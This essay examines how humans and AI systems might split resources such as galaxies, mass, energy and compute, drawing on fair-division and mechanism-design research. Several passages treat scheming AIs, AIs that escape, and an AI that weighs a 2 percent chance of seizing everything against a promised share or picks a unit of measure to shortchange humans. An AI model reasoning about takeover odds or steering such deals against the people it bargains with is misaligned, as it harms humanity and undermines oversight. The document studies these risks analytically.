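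Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* quotes a 2024 suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which people could use, resell or donate to cancer research. This is a physical share of a sort that every person would receive, though the fraction is still to be agreed. By contrast, Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, which would be a claim to a fraction of its earnings rather than to a particular quantity of a resource.

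### Promising resources to AIs

Other writers would give AIs a share, some because AIs may have interests that count morally, and others because an AI with something to gain from peace is less dangerous.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that could get far more well-being from a given resource than a human can. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, the third option is almost as good as the second. They suggest that ordinary humans might also find the third option more than 90 percent as desirable as having everything themselves, because the economy would be many times larger than today's.

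That suggestion depends on human wants levelling off. Wants do level off for mansions, as the critic of Plan A agrees. But *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that the number of years a person can live in the far future grows nearly in proportion to the resources they control. If so, someone who mainly wants to go on living would find 0.01 percent of the resources about 0.01 percent as good as all of them.

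The argument from safety is more like a bargain. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that developers offer payment to AIs that secretly have their own goals, in return for honest work or revealing those goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, because they would then have something to lose in a conflict. Plan A includes a milder version, in which humans prepare to trade with any AI that escapes or nearly escapes.

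Suppose an AI believes it has a 2 percent chance of seizing everything and will get nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, any promised share above 2 percent is better for it than trying, provided it believes the promise. An AI that gains less from each additional unit of resources would accept a smaller share. But today's AIs would be in the same position as the humans in the running example, because they'd be accepting a percentage of goods whose uses neither side yet understands.

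Dividing resources per head would not work between humans and AIs, because software can copy itself. If a trillion AIs and 8 billion humans had equal claims, humans would together hold about 0.8 percent, and about 0.4 percent after the AIs doubled their numbers. The problem can arise among humans too. A reader of the critic's essay objected that people might clone themselves to win more in later rounds of allocation, and the critic replied that a person and all their clones could count as one party. A fixed fraction for humanity as a whole removes the AIs' incentive to multiply, but people would still have to agree on how to divide that fraction.

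### Galaxies and volume

The largest resource that any of these proposals would divide is the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies. *If the stars were given out today* multiplies Ord's figure by the common estimate of 100 billion stars per galaxy to get 2 × 10²¹ stars.

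With 8 billion people, an equal share is 2.5 galaxies, or 250 billion stars. If AIs take half, each person gets 1.25 galaxies. If humans get only the 0.01 percent in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison, each person gets 25 million stars. *If the stars were given out today* instead divides the stars in proportion to present wealth, which gives people with less than $10,000 an average of about 3 billion stars each and people with more than $1 million an average of about 8 trillion.

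Waiting would put little of this out of reach. The reachable region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, that radius shrinks by roughly one light-year per year, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion, and three or four galaxies pass out of reach each year. Holding back some claims for a thousand years would lose fewer than 4,000 galaxies out of 20 billion.

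But the galaxies are far from interchangeable. Some have a few thousand stars and others have trillions. A probe that reaches a galaxy near the edge of the region can never send anything back to Earth, which makes that galaxy useless to an owner who stays at home but might not matter to one who sends a colony there.

Equal volumes would contain unequal numbers of galaxies. If the reachable region were divided equally among 8 billion people, each person would get a cube about 13 million light-years on a side. The average cube would contain 2.5 galaxies, but one covering most of the Virgo Cluster would contain more than a thousand, and one in the middle of a cosmic void might contain none.

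Distance is no better as a unit. The critic of Plan A suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell to some later competition or civic process. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first sphere, and the third has 19 times. The amount of matter grows more slowly than the volume, because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disk and the larger shells extend above and below it. The first round would divide only the stars near Earth, roughly ten million of them, or about one for every 800 people.

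### Mass

Mass seems safer, because it doesn't change with location and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. But equal masses can consist of very different things.

If the humans and the AI agreed to split the solar system equally by mass, the AI could satisfy the agreement exactly by giving the humans their half as solar gas, because the Sun accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the total. The AI would keep the rest of the Sun and every planet, including Earth.

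The same thing could happen on a larger scale. About five sixths of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which astronomers detect by its gravity but nobody knows how to use. If humans owned half of all matter by mass, their share could consist entirely of dark matter, leaving the AI with all the gas, stars and planets. By today's understanding that would be a disaster for the humans, but it might turn out well for them, since dark matter is as good an example as any in physics of a resource whose value is unknown.

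### Energy

People who want computers, transport or heat might prefer shares measured in energy. *How to make the future better* mentions a billionfold increase in energy as the kind of gain the solar system's resources could bring. Sunlight alone would make that increase plausible, because Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Split equally among 8 billion people, that output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts comes to nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts each, more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today.

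Anyone can measure the flow of sunlight, but stored energy is harder to count because the usable amount depends on what the owner knows how to do with the fuel. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of the energy equivalent of its mass (E = mc²). Matter spiralling into a black hole can release about 6 percent if the hole isn't rotating and up to 42 percent if it is rotating as fast as possible. Iron releases no energy by fusion, because its nuclei are already among the most tightly bound, but it would release as much as the same mass of hydrogen when spiralling into a black hole.

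A party that knew only about fusion would record a ton of iron as containing no usable energy and let the other side have it. A ton of iron equals a ton of hydrogen if the unit is kilograms, but if the unit is joules, the comparison depends on which technologies the parties have in mind, and the AI will probably have more in mind than the humans.

Energy is useful only when there is somewhere colder for heat to go. A sealed box of hot gas at a uniform temperature contains plenty of energy, but no engine inside the box can extract work from it. A claim to energy is therefore incomplete unless it includes somewhere to put waste heat.

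### Why the date of use matters

For a computer, the cost of waste heat has a known floor. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T releases heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The colder the surroundings, the more bits a joule can erase.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Most bits that one joule can erase |
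|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Empty space today | 2.7 K | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Empty space in the far future | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁵³ |

The last row describes the universe more than a trillion years from now, when expansion will have cooled the background radiation about as far as it can. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković used this reasoning to explain why we see no aliens. An advanced civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather resources and lie dormant until the universe was cold, because the same resources would then allow about 10³⁰ times as much computation.

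Suppose the humans and the AI each take a thousand tons of hydrogen. The humans fuse theirs this century to run computers in the cold of space, while the AI stores its hydrogen for about a trillion years before fusing it. Both get the same amount of energy, but on this account the AI can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as the humans.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of disorder only by sending heat into the cosmic background. The present universe is full of systems that could become more disordered, and a computer can transfer its disorder to one of those. Each bit erased uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of the sky. For example, a blank memory of a trillion zeros can take in a trillion unwanted bits once, whether today or in the far future. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept that the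 background may be the only place left for disorder in the distant future, but say that a civilization need not wait until then to become active.

Their objection seems right to the extent that such reservoirs are available, and it changes what the humans should ask for. If Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković were right, a share of energy would be worth most to an owner who could store it almost indefinitely. If their critics are right, the scarce resource is order, which physicists call negentropy. A party with half the energy and none of the reservoirs could then run short while the other side still had plenty. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* also measures galaxies by their negentropy, because its author expects negentropy to determine how long people can live. Specialists who agreed on the relevant laws still disagreed about which physical quantity limits computation,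 so negotiators who pick a unit today could easily pick the wrong one.

### Computing capacity as a unit

Computation is harder to divide directly than it may seem, because no law of physics fixes how many operations a given amount of energy can support. Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, not to computing as such, and Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything by keeping its steps reversible. A party with better designs will therefore get more computation from an equal share of energy.

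Counting operations on actual machines avoids that difficulty but creates others. A slice of GPT-7's compute is a claim to time on machines that will be obsolete within a few years, and it gives its owner no share of the matter or energy used to build later machines. Two computers that perform the same number of operations per second can differ greatly in memory and in how fast their parts exchange data. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way's disk, so a computer that large would be useless to one person who wanted a quick answer, but it could serve billions of separate minds that each stayed in one place. Equal capacity also leaves the humans with one percent of the AI's output if the AI's programs need a hundredth as many operations as theirs for the same task.

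Computing capacity also suits some owners better than others. A person who wants to live among forests on Earth needs land and sunlight, and has little use for an enormous processor.

### Whether choosing a unit is already a valuation

Each of these units treats certain things as equal. By mass, a ton of dark matter counts the same as a ton of farmland, and by volume, a cube of empty space counts the same as an equal cube containing a cluster of galaxies. A critic of physical shares can therefore say that they still involve valuation, hidden in the choice of unit.

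The algebra supports the critic. Suppose there are Q₁ tons of one good, Q₂ of another and so on, and that a ton of each counts for c₁, c₂ and so on in the chosen unit. The humans hold x₁, x₂ and so on, and have exactly half when

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = ½(c₁Q₁ + c₂Q₂ + …).

The c's play the same role as the earlier w's, which stood for what each good was worth to the humans, except that one set of c's applies to everybody. If the running example has 10 tons of A and 10 tons of B, and the parties count by mass, then all of A is exactly half of the total. The humans might accept A as their share and later find that it was worth 10 points out of 100 to them, compared with the 9.1 that adjusted winner left them.

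A physical measure gives the humans little protection if the AI chooses it. The AI can propose the unit under which the goods it wants count for least, without lying about what anything is worth, and the humans may not know why it prefers tons to joules.

Political philosophers have debated a version of this problem that concerns countries. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that all people have an equal claim to the world's natural resources. Under his proposal, owners would pay the rental value of their sites, excluding improvements, into a global fund, which would pay an equal amount to every person. The common unit is the price a site would fetch in a competitive market, rather than a number of acres or barrels.

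David Miller argues in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) that there is no neutral way to value a country's resources. The price of land depends partly on the rules about its use. If a community lifts a ban on building on its farmland, the price may rise tenfold although the soil hasn't changed. Measuring resources by price therefore builds in one set of rules and tastes, which another society could reasonably reject. Miller concludes that equal shares of natural resources can't serve as a principle of global justice.

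Paula Casal's *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) compares Steiner's fund, which charges people for what they own, with Thomas Pogge's proposed levy on the resources that countries use or sell. Casal prefers a progressive tax, under which those who benefit more from natural resources pay a larger proportion. Many people would find this fairer than equal acres, but someone would have to judge how much each party benefits.

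Market prices can help humans who cannot value B, but only if several informed bidders compete for it. The humans then don't need to know what B is for, because the bids of those who do know will push up the price. In the running example, the AI would pay up to 80 for B, and the humans think it's worth 10. If the AI is the only other bidder, it can win B by bidding just above 10. Steiner's fund would then collect about 10 for B, and the humans' half would be about 5. A rival AI willing to pay 75 would push the price to 75, unless the two AIs agreed not to bid against each other.

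Miller's argument shows that no single measure is neutral, and it applies to tons and joules at least as much as to prices. The humans still have reason to measure, because if they agree on nothing, the resources go to whoever reaches them first, presumably the AI.

### Dividing every quantity separately

The humans can avoid choosing one unit by taking half of each good. If x₁ is half of Q₁, x₂ is half of Q₂ and so on, the equation above holds whatever the c's are, because the factor of ½ comes out of the sum, as f did. No other division works for every choice of c's. If c₁ is 1 and the other c's are 0, the humans have half only if they hold half of the first good, and the same argument applies to each of the other goods. The humans would therefore get half of the planets, half of the Sun, half of the ordinary matter and half of the dark matter.

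By the ham sandwich theorem, a single flat cut can halve any three quantities spread through three-dimensional space, such as the hydrogen, iron and water in a region, however unevenly they are spread. Along a line, two parties can halve any q quantities with at most q cuts, and Noga Alon proved in *Splitting Necklaces* (1987) that k parties need at most (k − 1)q cuts for equal shares. If each quantity lies in its own stretch of the line, two parties need a separate cut for each one. Dividing a strip of territory so that both sides get half of each of 90 chemical elements could therefore break it into 91 pieces.

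The humans can also largely check such a division, because they can weigh iridium even if they have no idea what it will be good for in a thousand years.

They cannot halve a quantity that isn't on the list. In 1930, people used uranium mainly to color glass and ceramics, and nobody had yet discovered that about 0.7 percent of it is a lighter isotope, uranium-235, which later proved able to sustain a chain reaction. Suppose two parties had divided 100 tons of uranium by mass that year, and one secretly knew how to separate isotopes. That party could have removed all the uranium-235 from the 50 tons it delivered and kept the full 100 tons' worth, some 700 kilograms, for itself. The other party's chemists would have weighed and tested their half and found nothing wrong.

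Dividing untreated ore at random would have prevented this, because every lump of natural uranium contains nearly the same proportion of each isotope. Randomly assigning many small portions evens out undiscovered properties as well as known ones, but the agreement would have to bar the AI from processing the material first. The limits of fine cutting still apply, so this method would not work for a property that belongs to a whole arrangement, such as a planet's magnetic field or an ecosystem.

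The humans could ask the AI which quantities to add to the list. Adding one that doesn't matter would do little harm beyond the work of dividing it. But if the AI leaves out the one that matters most, the humans could lose nearly everything, and they would not detect the loss with the measurements they know how to make.

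## How much efficiency is lost?

Taking half of every quantity spares the humans from choosing a unit, but the split doesn't depend on what either side wants. If one side cares only about resource A and the other only about resource B, each gets half of what it wants when it could have had all of it.

### The worst case

One way to measure the loss is to add up the values the parties place on what they receive. Each party's values are first scaled to total 1 across all the goods, so that no party counts for more by using bigger numbers. Preferences are linear, meaning values add up across goods and half of a good is worth half as much as the whole.

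With n parties, equal splitting gives each of them 1/n, so the sum is 1. No party can get more than 1, so the sum cannot exceed n under any division. Equal splitting therefore achieves at least 1/n of the greatest possible sum, which is half when there are two parties.

The loss is that large only when no two parties want any of the same goods. If four parties each want only one good, and each wants a different one, equal splitting gives each party a quarter of the good it wants, so the sum is 1 instead of a possible 4. But if all the parties have the same valuation, every complete division gives a sum of 1, and equal splitting loses nothing.

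The number of goods also limits the loss. Giving each good to the party that values it most produces the greatest sum, and each good adds at most 1. With two goods, the greatest sum is at most 2, so equal splitting achieves at least half of the greatest sum, however many parties there are.

For two parties and two goods there is an exact formula. If one party places a fraction s of its total value on A and the other places a fraction t, the greatest sum is

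max(s, t) + max(1 − s, 1 − t) = 1 + |s − t|.

Equal splitting achieves 1 of this, so the loss is |s − t|. The loss depends on how differently the parties weigh the goods against each other, and B can be enormously valuable without increasing it.

The 1/n bound holds with diminishing returns but not with thresholds. If two parties each have a project that needs 60 of 100 units of energy, an equal split leaves both unfinished, even though there is enough energy to finish one.

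### A loss that is mostly a mistake

In the running example, the values first reported are 90 and 10 for the humans and 20 and 80 for the AI. With these values, equal splitting gives each side 50 points and adjusted winner gives each side 81.8, so equal splitting appears to lose each side 31.8 points.

But if the humans had reported their true values of 10 and 90, each side would have received only about 52.9 points, so the actual loss from equal splitting is about 2.9 points per side. More than nine tenths of the apparent loss came from the humans' mistake about B.

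The table shows how the result depends on the humans' true values when the AI's values stay at 20 and 80. The last column gives the sum of both sides' true scores when adjusted winner uses the humans' original report of 90 and 10. Equal splitting always gives a total of 100.

| Humans' true values for A and B | Each side's score in the best balanced division | Loss to each side from equal splitting | Total if adjusted winner uses the original report |
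|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 81.8 | 31.8 | 163.6 |
| 50 and 50 | 61.5 | 11.5 | 127.3 |
| 20 and 80 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 and 90 | 52.9 | 2.9 | 90.9 |
| 0 and 100 | 55.6 | 5.6 | 81.8 |

If A is truly worth less than 20 to the humans, equal splitting produces a higher total than adjusted winner. If A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 90, the adjusted winner division isn't Pareto efficient either. The humans could trade all their A for a fifth of B, which would raise their score from 9.1 to 18 and the AI's from 81.8 to 84.

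A mistake in the humans' reported values can also hide a loss. Had they reported 20 and 80, the same as the AI, equal splitting would have looked efficient. But if their true values were 90 and 10, each side would have lost 31.8 points. Humans who are unaware of B's uses therefore can't calculate the loss in advance, though they know that with linear preferences it cannot exceed half the greatest possible sum.

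The loss is probably small for resources such as energy, because humans and AIs can both use them for almost any aim. It could be much larger for goods that suit only humans or only AIs.

### When the parties really do want different things

Suppose the humans and the AI are dividing Earth and Jupiter, and both understand perfectly what each planet can do. The humans want somewhere to live and put 95 points on Earth and 5 on Jupiter. The AI wants raw material and puts 5 on Earth and 95 on Jupiter. Splitting each planet equally gives each side 50 points, but each could have had 95 by taking the planet it prefers. Equal splitting therefore achieves only 53 percent of the greatest possible total, even though neither side is mistaken about either planet.

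Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks in the United States, lost efficiency in this way for years. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) describes how the charity used to allot food by the pound, in proportion to the population and poverty of each food bank's area. A pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of peanut butter. Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system that replaced this one, recalled in Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) that the director of an Idaho food bank already had a warehouse full of potatoes and kept getting food he didn't need.

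In 2005 the charity began giving food banks an artificial currency, again according to need, and letting them bid for truckloads. The bids showed that weight had been a poor measure of value, since food banks would give up 116 pounds of produce for one pound of pasta. About 30 percent of them ended up with more than twice as many pounds of food as the old system would have given them, while another 25 percent chose to take less than half as many, often of better food.

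In the published version of the paper, Prendergast (2022) estimates that moving food between food banks in this way raised its value by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. The old system therefore achieved about 83 percent of the value that bidding did. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used records of individual bids to estimate a larger gain, equal to 32.7 percent more food.

Only part of that gain reflects efficiency lost to equal splitting. The old system offered whole truckloads one at a time, so food banks got similar mixtures of food only on average. Altmann attributes 48 percent of the improvement to letting food banks see many loads at once before deciding. Equal splitting still lost some efficiency, because the food banks knew what they needed. Altmann notes that the old system would have been optimal if all the food banks had shared the same preferences and storage capacity.

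### What truthful rules can achieve without money

A rule that uses the parties' reports can do better than equal splitting, but it also gives them reasons to lie.

The simplest such rule gives each good to whoever reports more points for it. If everyone reports honestly, this produces the greatest total value. But suppose the humans value A at 30 and B at 70, while the AI reports 20 and 80. If the humans report honestly, they get A, which is worth 30 points to them. If they report 15 and 85 instead, they get B, which is worth 70.

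Payments can discourage such lies by charging each party for what it takes from the others. But parties that are dividing everything may have nothing left to pay with, so researchers have looked for strategy-proof rules that need no money.

Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, rates rules for two parties by the fraction of the greatest possible sum of the parties' values that each rule achieves in the worst case. Equal splitting scores 1/2. For two goods, Cheung derives a rule that scores 5/6. Under this rule, each party starts with half of each good. Its share of a good grows as its own report for that good rises from 20 to 80 points, and shrinks as the other party's report rises over that range. Reports below 20 count as 20, and reports above 80 count as 80.

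A party that raises its report for A must lower its report for B, so it gains some A and loses some B. The rule sets the exchange rates so that, at an honest report, a small gain is worth exactly as much as the loss. If the party exaggerates, it loses more than it gains.

For the reports in the running example, this rule gives all of A to the humans and all of B to the AI. This division maximizes the sum of the reported values, but it is worth only 10 true points to the humans. If the humans come to understand B and report their true values of 10 and 90, the rule, which Cheung believes is the best of its kind, gives each side half of each good, just as equal splitting would.

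Cheung's calculations show that, for two goods, no rule that hands out everything can score more than a billionth above 5/6. A rule that withholds some of the goods can do slightly better, but none can score above 0.8644.

The problem gets harder with more goods. For two parties and any number of goods, Cheung gives a rule that scores at least 0.67776, compared with 0.5 for equal splitting. The rule is a weighted average of three others, with nearly half the weight on one that switches to equal splitting whenever that produces a higher sum.

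### Discarding goods to keep reports honest

The other rules in that average discard some of the goods. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) developed this method for any number of parties. It compares each party's result with what that party would get in the proportionally fair division, which maximizes the product of the parties' values. In a switch from that division to any other, the parties' percentage losses add up to at least as much as their percentage gains.

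Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2018) prove in *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* that, for two parties with linear preferences, the benchmark always achieves at least 93.3 percent of the greatest possible sum. But no strategy-proof rule can always produce the benchmark without payments, so they look for rules that come close.

Their Partial Allocation mechanism works in three steps:

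1. It calculates the proportionally fair division from the reports.
2. For each party, it repeats the calculation as if that party were absent.
3. It lets the party keep only a fraction of its bundle. The fraction is the product of the others' values with the party present, divided by the same product with the party absent.

Each party keeps only a fraction of its bundle, and the rest is discarded. A party loses more of its bundle the more its presence reduces the value the others receive, so the discarded goods serve the same purpose as a payment. With two equally entitled parties, the fraction one party keeps equals the value the other places on its own bundle divided by the value the other places on all the goods.

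In the running example, the proportionally fair division under the original reports gives A to the humans (90 points) and B to the AI (80 points). The humans then keep 80 percent of A and the AI keeps 90 percent of B, so each gets 72 points by those reports. The true value of what the humans keep is 8 points.

Honest and informed reports lead to more waste. If the humans report their true values, the proportionally fair division gives them 5/8 of B, worth 56.25 points to them, and gives the AI everything else, worth 50 points to it. After the reductions, each side has about 28.1 points, and nearly half of each good goes unused. Equal splitting would give each side 50 points. The mechanism wastes the most when the parties want the same things, which is also when equal splitting works best.

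Cole and colleagues prove that their mechanism gives every equally entitled party at least 1/e, or about 36.8 percent, of the value it would get in the proportionally fair division, however many parties there are. For two parties the guarantee rises to one half, but an equal split guarantees that too, because each party gets half of the total value, which is at least half of what it would get in that division. The mechanism guarantees more than an equal split when there are more parties. Among ten, it guarantees each party about 38.7 percent of its proportionally fair value, compared with 10 percent under an equal split.

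No strategy-proof rule without money can guarantee every party more than (n + 1)/2n of its benchmark value, where n is the number of parties. This limit is three quarters for two parties and approaches one half as n grows. So even if the humans could report their values correctly, such a rule could not guarantee them the full benefit of an efficient division.

### Dividing a strip of land

Land raises a further difficulty because a party usually wants one unbroken piece. Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, study two parties who divide a strip of land into one stretch each. A party always prefers a stretch to any smaller part of it, but the value it places on a stretch need not equal the sum of the values it places on the parts. Each party therefore has a single balanced cut, the point where it would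 be equally happy with the land on either side.

Bhattacharya and Khare prove that a rule can be strategy-proof, envy-free and Pareto efficient if and only if the preferences it must handle have no more than two different balanced cuts among them, though any number of preferences can share a cut.

Suppose a strip of land is 100 kilometers long and every party's balanced cut is at either kilometer 30 or kilometer 60. One party reports its cut. If it reports 30, it gets the land west of kilometer 30, and if it reports 60, it gets the land east of kilometer 60. The other party takes the rest and is content, because its own cut cannot be west of 30 or east of 60.

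The reporting party can't gain by lying. If its true cut is at kilometer 30, the western piece is worth as much to it as all the land east of that point, and a lie would get it only the land east of kilometer 60. The rule is a version of divide and choose in which the chooser's decision is known beforehand. When there are exactly two possible cuts, only this rule and the same rule with the roles reversed have all three properties.

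Adding a third possible cut, at kilometer 45, makes the three properties incompatible. A party whose cut is at 45 cannot tell which side the other will want, so the rule has to use both reports. Bhattacharya and Khare show that a party whose cut is at 30 can then sometimes gain by claiming that its cut is at 45. Humans who don't know what the land is for can't narrow their later preferences down to two balanced cuts, so any rule they adopt may have to give up one of the properties.

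Cutting the strip at its midpoint is always strategy-proof. It is also envy-free and efficient if one party's balanced cut is at or west of the midpoint, the other's is at or east of it, and the first party gets the western half. For example, if the humans' balanced cut is at 30 and the AI's is at 60, the humans should get the west. If they got the east, both parties would want to swap. If the AI's balanced cut is at 40, both parties prefer the western half, and whoever gets the east will envy the other.

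When only the length of a stretch matters, everyone's balanced cut is at the midpoint, and an equal cut has all three properties. The same is true of any single homogeneous good that everyone wants more of. Thomson (2007) explains in *Fair Allocation Rules* that efficiency is then automatic, and that equal division conflicts with it only when there is more than one good.

Cutting land into many scattered pieces helps only in special cases. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) cites a truthful and envy-free rule for parties that each value certain parts of the land equally and the rest not at all. But it also cites a proof that no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional once a party can value some stretches more than others, even if the value is uniform within each stretch. Splitting several homogeneous goods equally avoids this problem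 because everyone knows where each good begins and ends.

### Trading from equal shares

Equal shares can also be a starting point for trade. The economist Duncan Foley proposed envy-freeness as a formal test in 1967, and *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) examined when a division can be both envy-free and efficient. The standard way to find such a division is a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. Everyone starts with an equal share of every good and faces the same prices. Each party sells what it holds and buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford. The prices are in equilibrium when total demand for each good equals the quantity available.

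In the running example, where the humans' true values are 10 for A and 90 for B, B costs four times as much as A in equilibrium. The humans sell their half of A and buy an additional eighth of B, which raises their score from 50 to 56.25. The AI gains half of A and gives up an eighth of B, each worth 10 points to it, so it stays at 50. This is also the proportionally fair division, and nobody has to discard anything.

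The result is envy-free because the initial shares are all worth the same at market prices, so each party could have bought any other party's bundle but chose its own.

This division is also efficient, meaning that no other division could make one party better off without making another worse off. If one did, the better-off party's new bundle would have to cost more than its budget, or that party would already have bought it. Every other party's new bundle would have to cost at least as much as its old one, or that party could have afforded something it liked better. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because both sets contain the same goods.

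Thomson states conditions under which such prices exist. The parties must want more of the goods, and they must like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Thresholds violate the second condition. With the two energy projects, an efficient division has to complete one of them, and the party whose project is left unfinished will envy the other. Trading therefore cannot produce a division that is both efficient and envy-free.

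The theory also assumes that no party can move the prices, which is reasonable for 200 food banks but not for one AI and a united humanity. If the humans value A at 10 points and B at 90, they would accept anything above about 5.6 percent of B for their half of A, and the AI would pay up to 12.5 percent. A tough negotiator could keep nearly all the gains from the trade. But if the humans know their own values, they can refuse any offer that leaves them with less than the 50 points they started with.

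All of this requires each party to know how it ranks the bundles it could buy. The Idaho director knew he didn't want more potatoes, so the bidding system only had to let him act on that. Equal holdings protect humans who don't know how to value B, but they would lose that protection by trading. If they still valued A at 90 and B at 10, they would willingly exchange their half of B for the AI's half of A.

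## When does envy return after a physical division?

If the humans made that exchange and then learned what B was for, they would value their own bundle at 10 points and the AI's at 90. They would envy the AI because they had traded. But envy, or something close to it, can also appear when nobody trades.

### Unequal fractions

Suppose the humans get 10 percent of every good and the AI gets 90 percent. If the humans prefer more of each good to less, they envy the AI from the first day. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019) calls envy-freeness compelling when all parties have equal entitlements, but entitlements are often unequal. Countries have different claims on humanitarian aid, and close relatives usually inherit more than distant ones.

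The usual replacement is *weighted envy-freeness*. Each party i has an entitlement wᵢ, such as 0.1 or 0.9. As *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* defines it, a division is weighted envy-free if, for every pair of parties i and j,

vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ,

where vᵢ(Aⱼ) is what j's bundle is worth by i's own valuation. So humans who are entitled to a tenth have no complaint if the AI's bundle is worth at most nine times as much to them as their own.

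A proportional split of homogeneous goods always passes the envy test. If the humans value all the goods together at W, they value their own 10% share at 0.1W and the AI's 90% share at 0.9W. Dividing each value by the size of the share gives W on both sides of the inequality. This is true for any W, so the result also holds for a valuation that the humans form later.

A split based on reported values has no such protection. Suppose humans are owed a tenth of the total value and put 90 points on A and 10 on B. They would accept a ninth of A as their share. If they later discover that A is worth 10 points to them and B is worth 90, their share is worth 1.1 points and the rest is worth 98.9, about 89 times as much.

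The result for proportional splits depends on values being additive. If value grows with the square of the quantity, the AI's 90 percent is worth 81 times as much as the humans' 10 percent, and the humans have weighted envy. If value grows with the square root, the AI's bundle is worth only three times as much as the humans'. The AI has weighted envy in that case, because by its own valuation it has less per unit of entitlement than the humans do, although it would never agree to swap.

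For a good that can't be split, a draw that the humans win with probability 0.1 is weighted envy-free ex ante. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (2026) cites a proof that two parties can always find a lottery over whole items that is weighted envy-free ex ante and, ex post, weighted envy-free up to the transfer of one item. But constructing that lottery requires both parties' valuations.

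Weighted envy-freeness can't show that a tenth is the right entitlement, because any uniform split passes if someone chooses the weights to match, even one that gives the humans 0.01 percent. Lahiri (1997), in *Share Equivalent and Equitarian Allocations for Problems of Fair Division*, treats the shares as given and calls them "the planner's contribution". In the related *Share Equivalent Allocations for Problems of Fair Division*, an entitlement is a party's share of the total in physical units.

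Humans and AIs have no planner above them to set the weights. They could set them by bargaining, but Shulman and Bostrom, in the 2020 draft of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right". They add that such weights offer no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have.

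### When one side can produce more

Even if the halves are equal when divided, the humans may later envy the AI's half. After a century, the AI's half of B might be full of machines while the humans' half lies untouched. The humans might well prefer the AI's half by then, even though they had no reason to prefer it on the day of the division.

Economists found a version of this problem when they applied envy-freeness to people who work, whose bundles include leisure as well as goods. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Fairness* (1974) that when people differ in ability, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free.

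Suppose Ada can harvest ten sacks of grain in a day and Ben can harvest one. Ada values a day of rest at eight sacks, and Ben values it at three. It is efficient for Ada to work, because she harvests more than her rest is worth to her, and for Ben to rest, because he would harvest less than his is worth to him. They have ten sacks to share. Ada will envy Ben unless she gets at least eight sacks more than he does, and Ben will envy Ada if the difference is more than three. Every division of the grain therefore leaves at least one of them envious.

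Varian's 1974 paper offers two solutions. One is to compare what people produce as well as what they consume. Ben then has to imagine not only having Ada's grain but also harvesting ten sacks himself, which would take him ten days. Under this test, which Varian calls wealth-fairness, Ben has no complaint however much Ada gets, and Ada has none if she keeps at least nine sacks.

Equal physical shares pass the same test if each side works only on its own half. The humans can't object to the AI's machines, because they couldn't have built them. The AI has no complaint either, because it could have made anything the humans made. Wealth-fairness therefore restores a fair and efficient outcome, but it lets the more able party keep everything its ability produces.

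Varian's other test, income-fairness, gives everyone the same income and values leisure at what the person could have earned by working. Ada's day counts as ten sacks and Ben's as one, so each has an income of 5.5. Ben spends one sack's worth on his day off and receives 4.5 sacks. A day off is priced at ten sacks for Ada, more than her income, so she works all day and receives 5.5. She gets only one sack more than Ben, who rested, so her ability has become a burden to her. Income-fairness between humans and an AI would divide the AI's working time along with the matter and energy, and a capable AI could object that its ability had become a burden in the same way.

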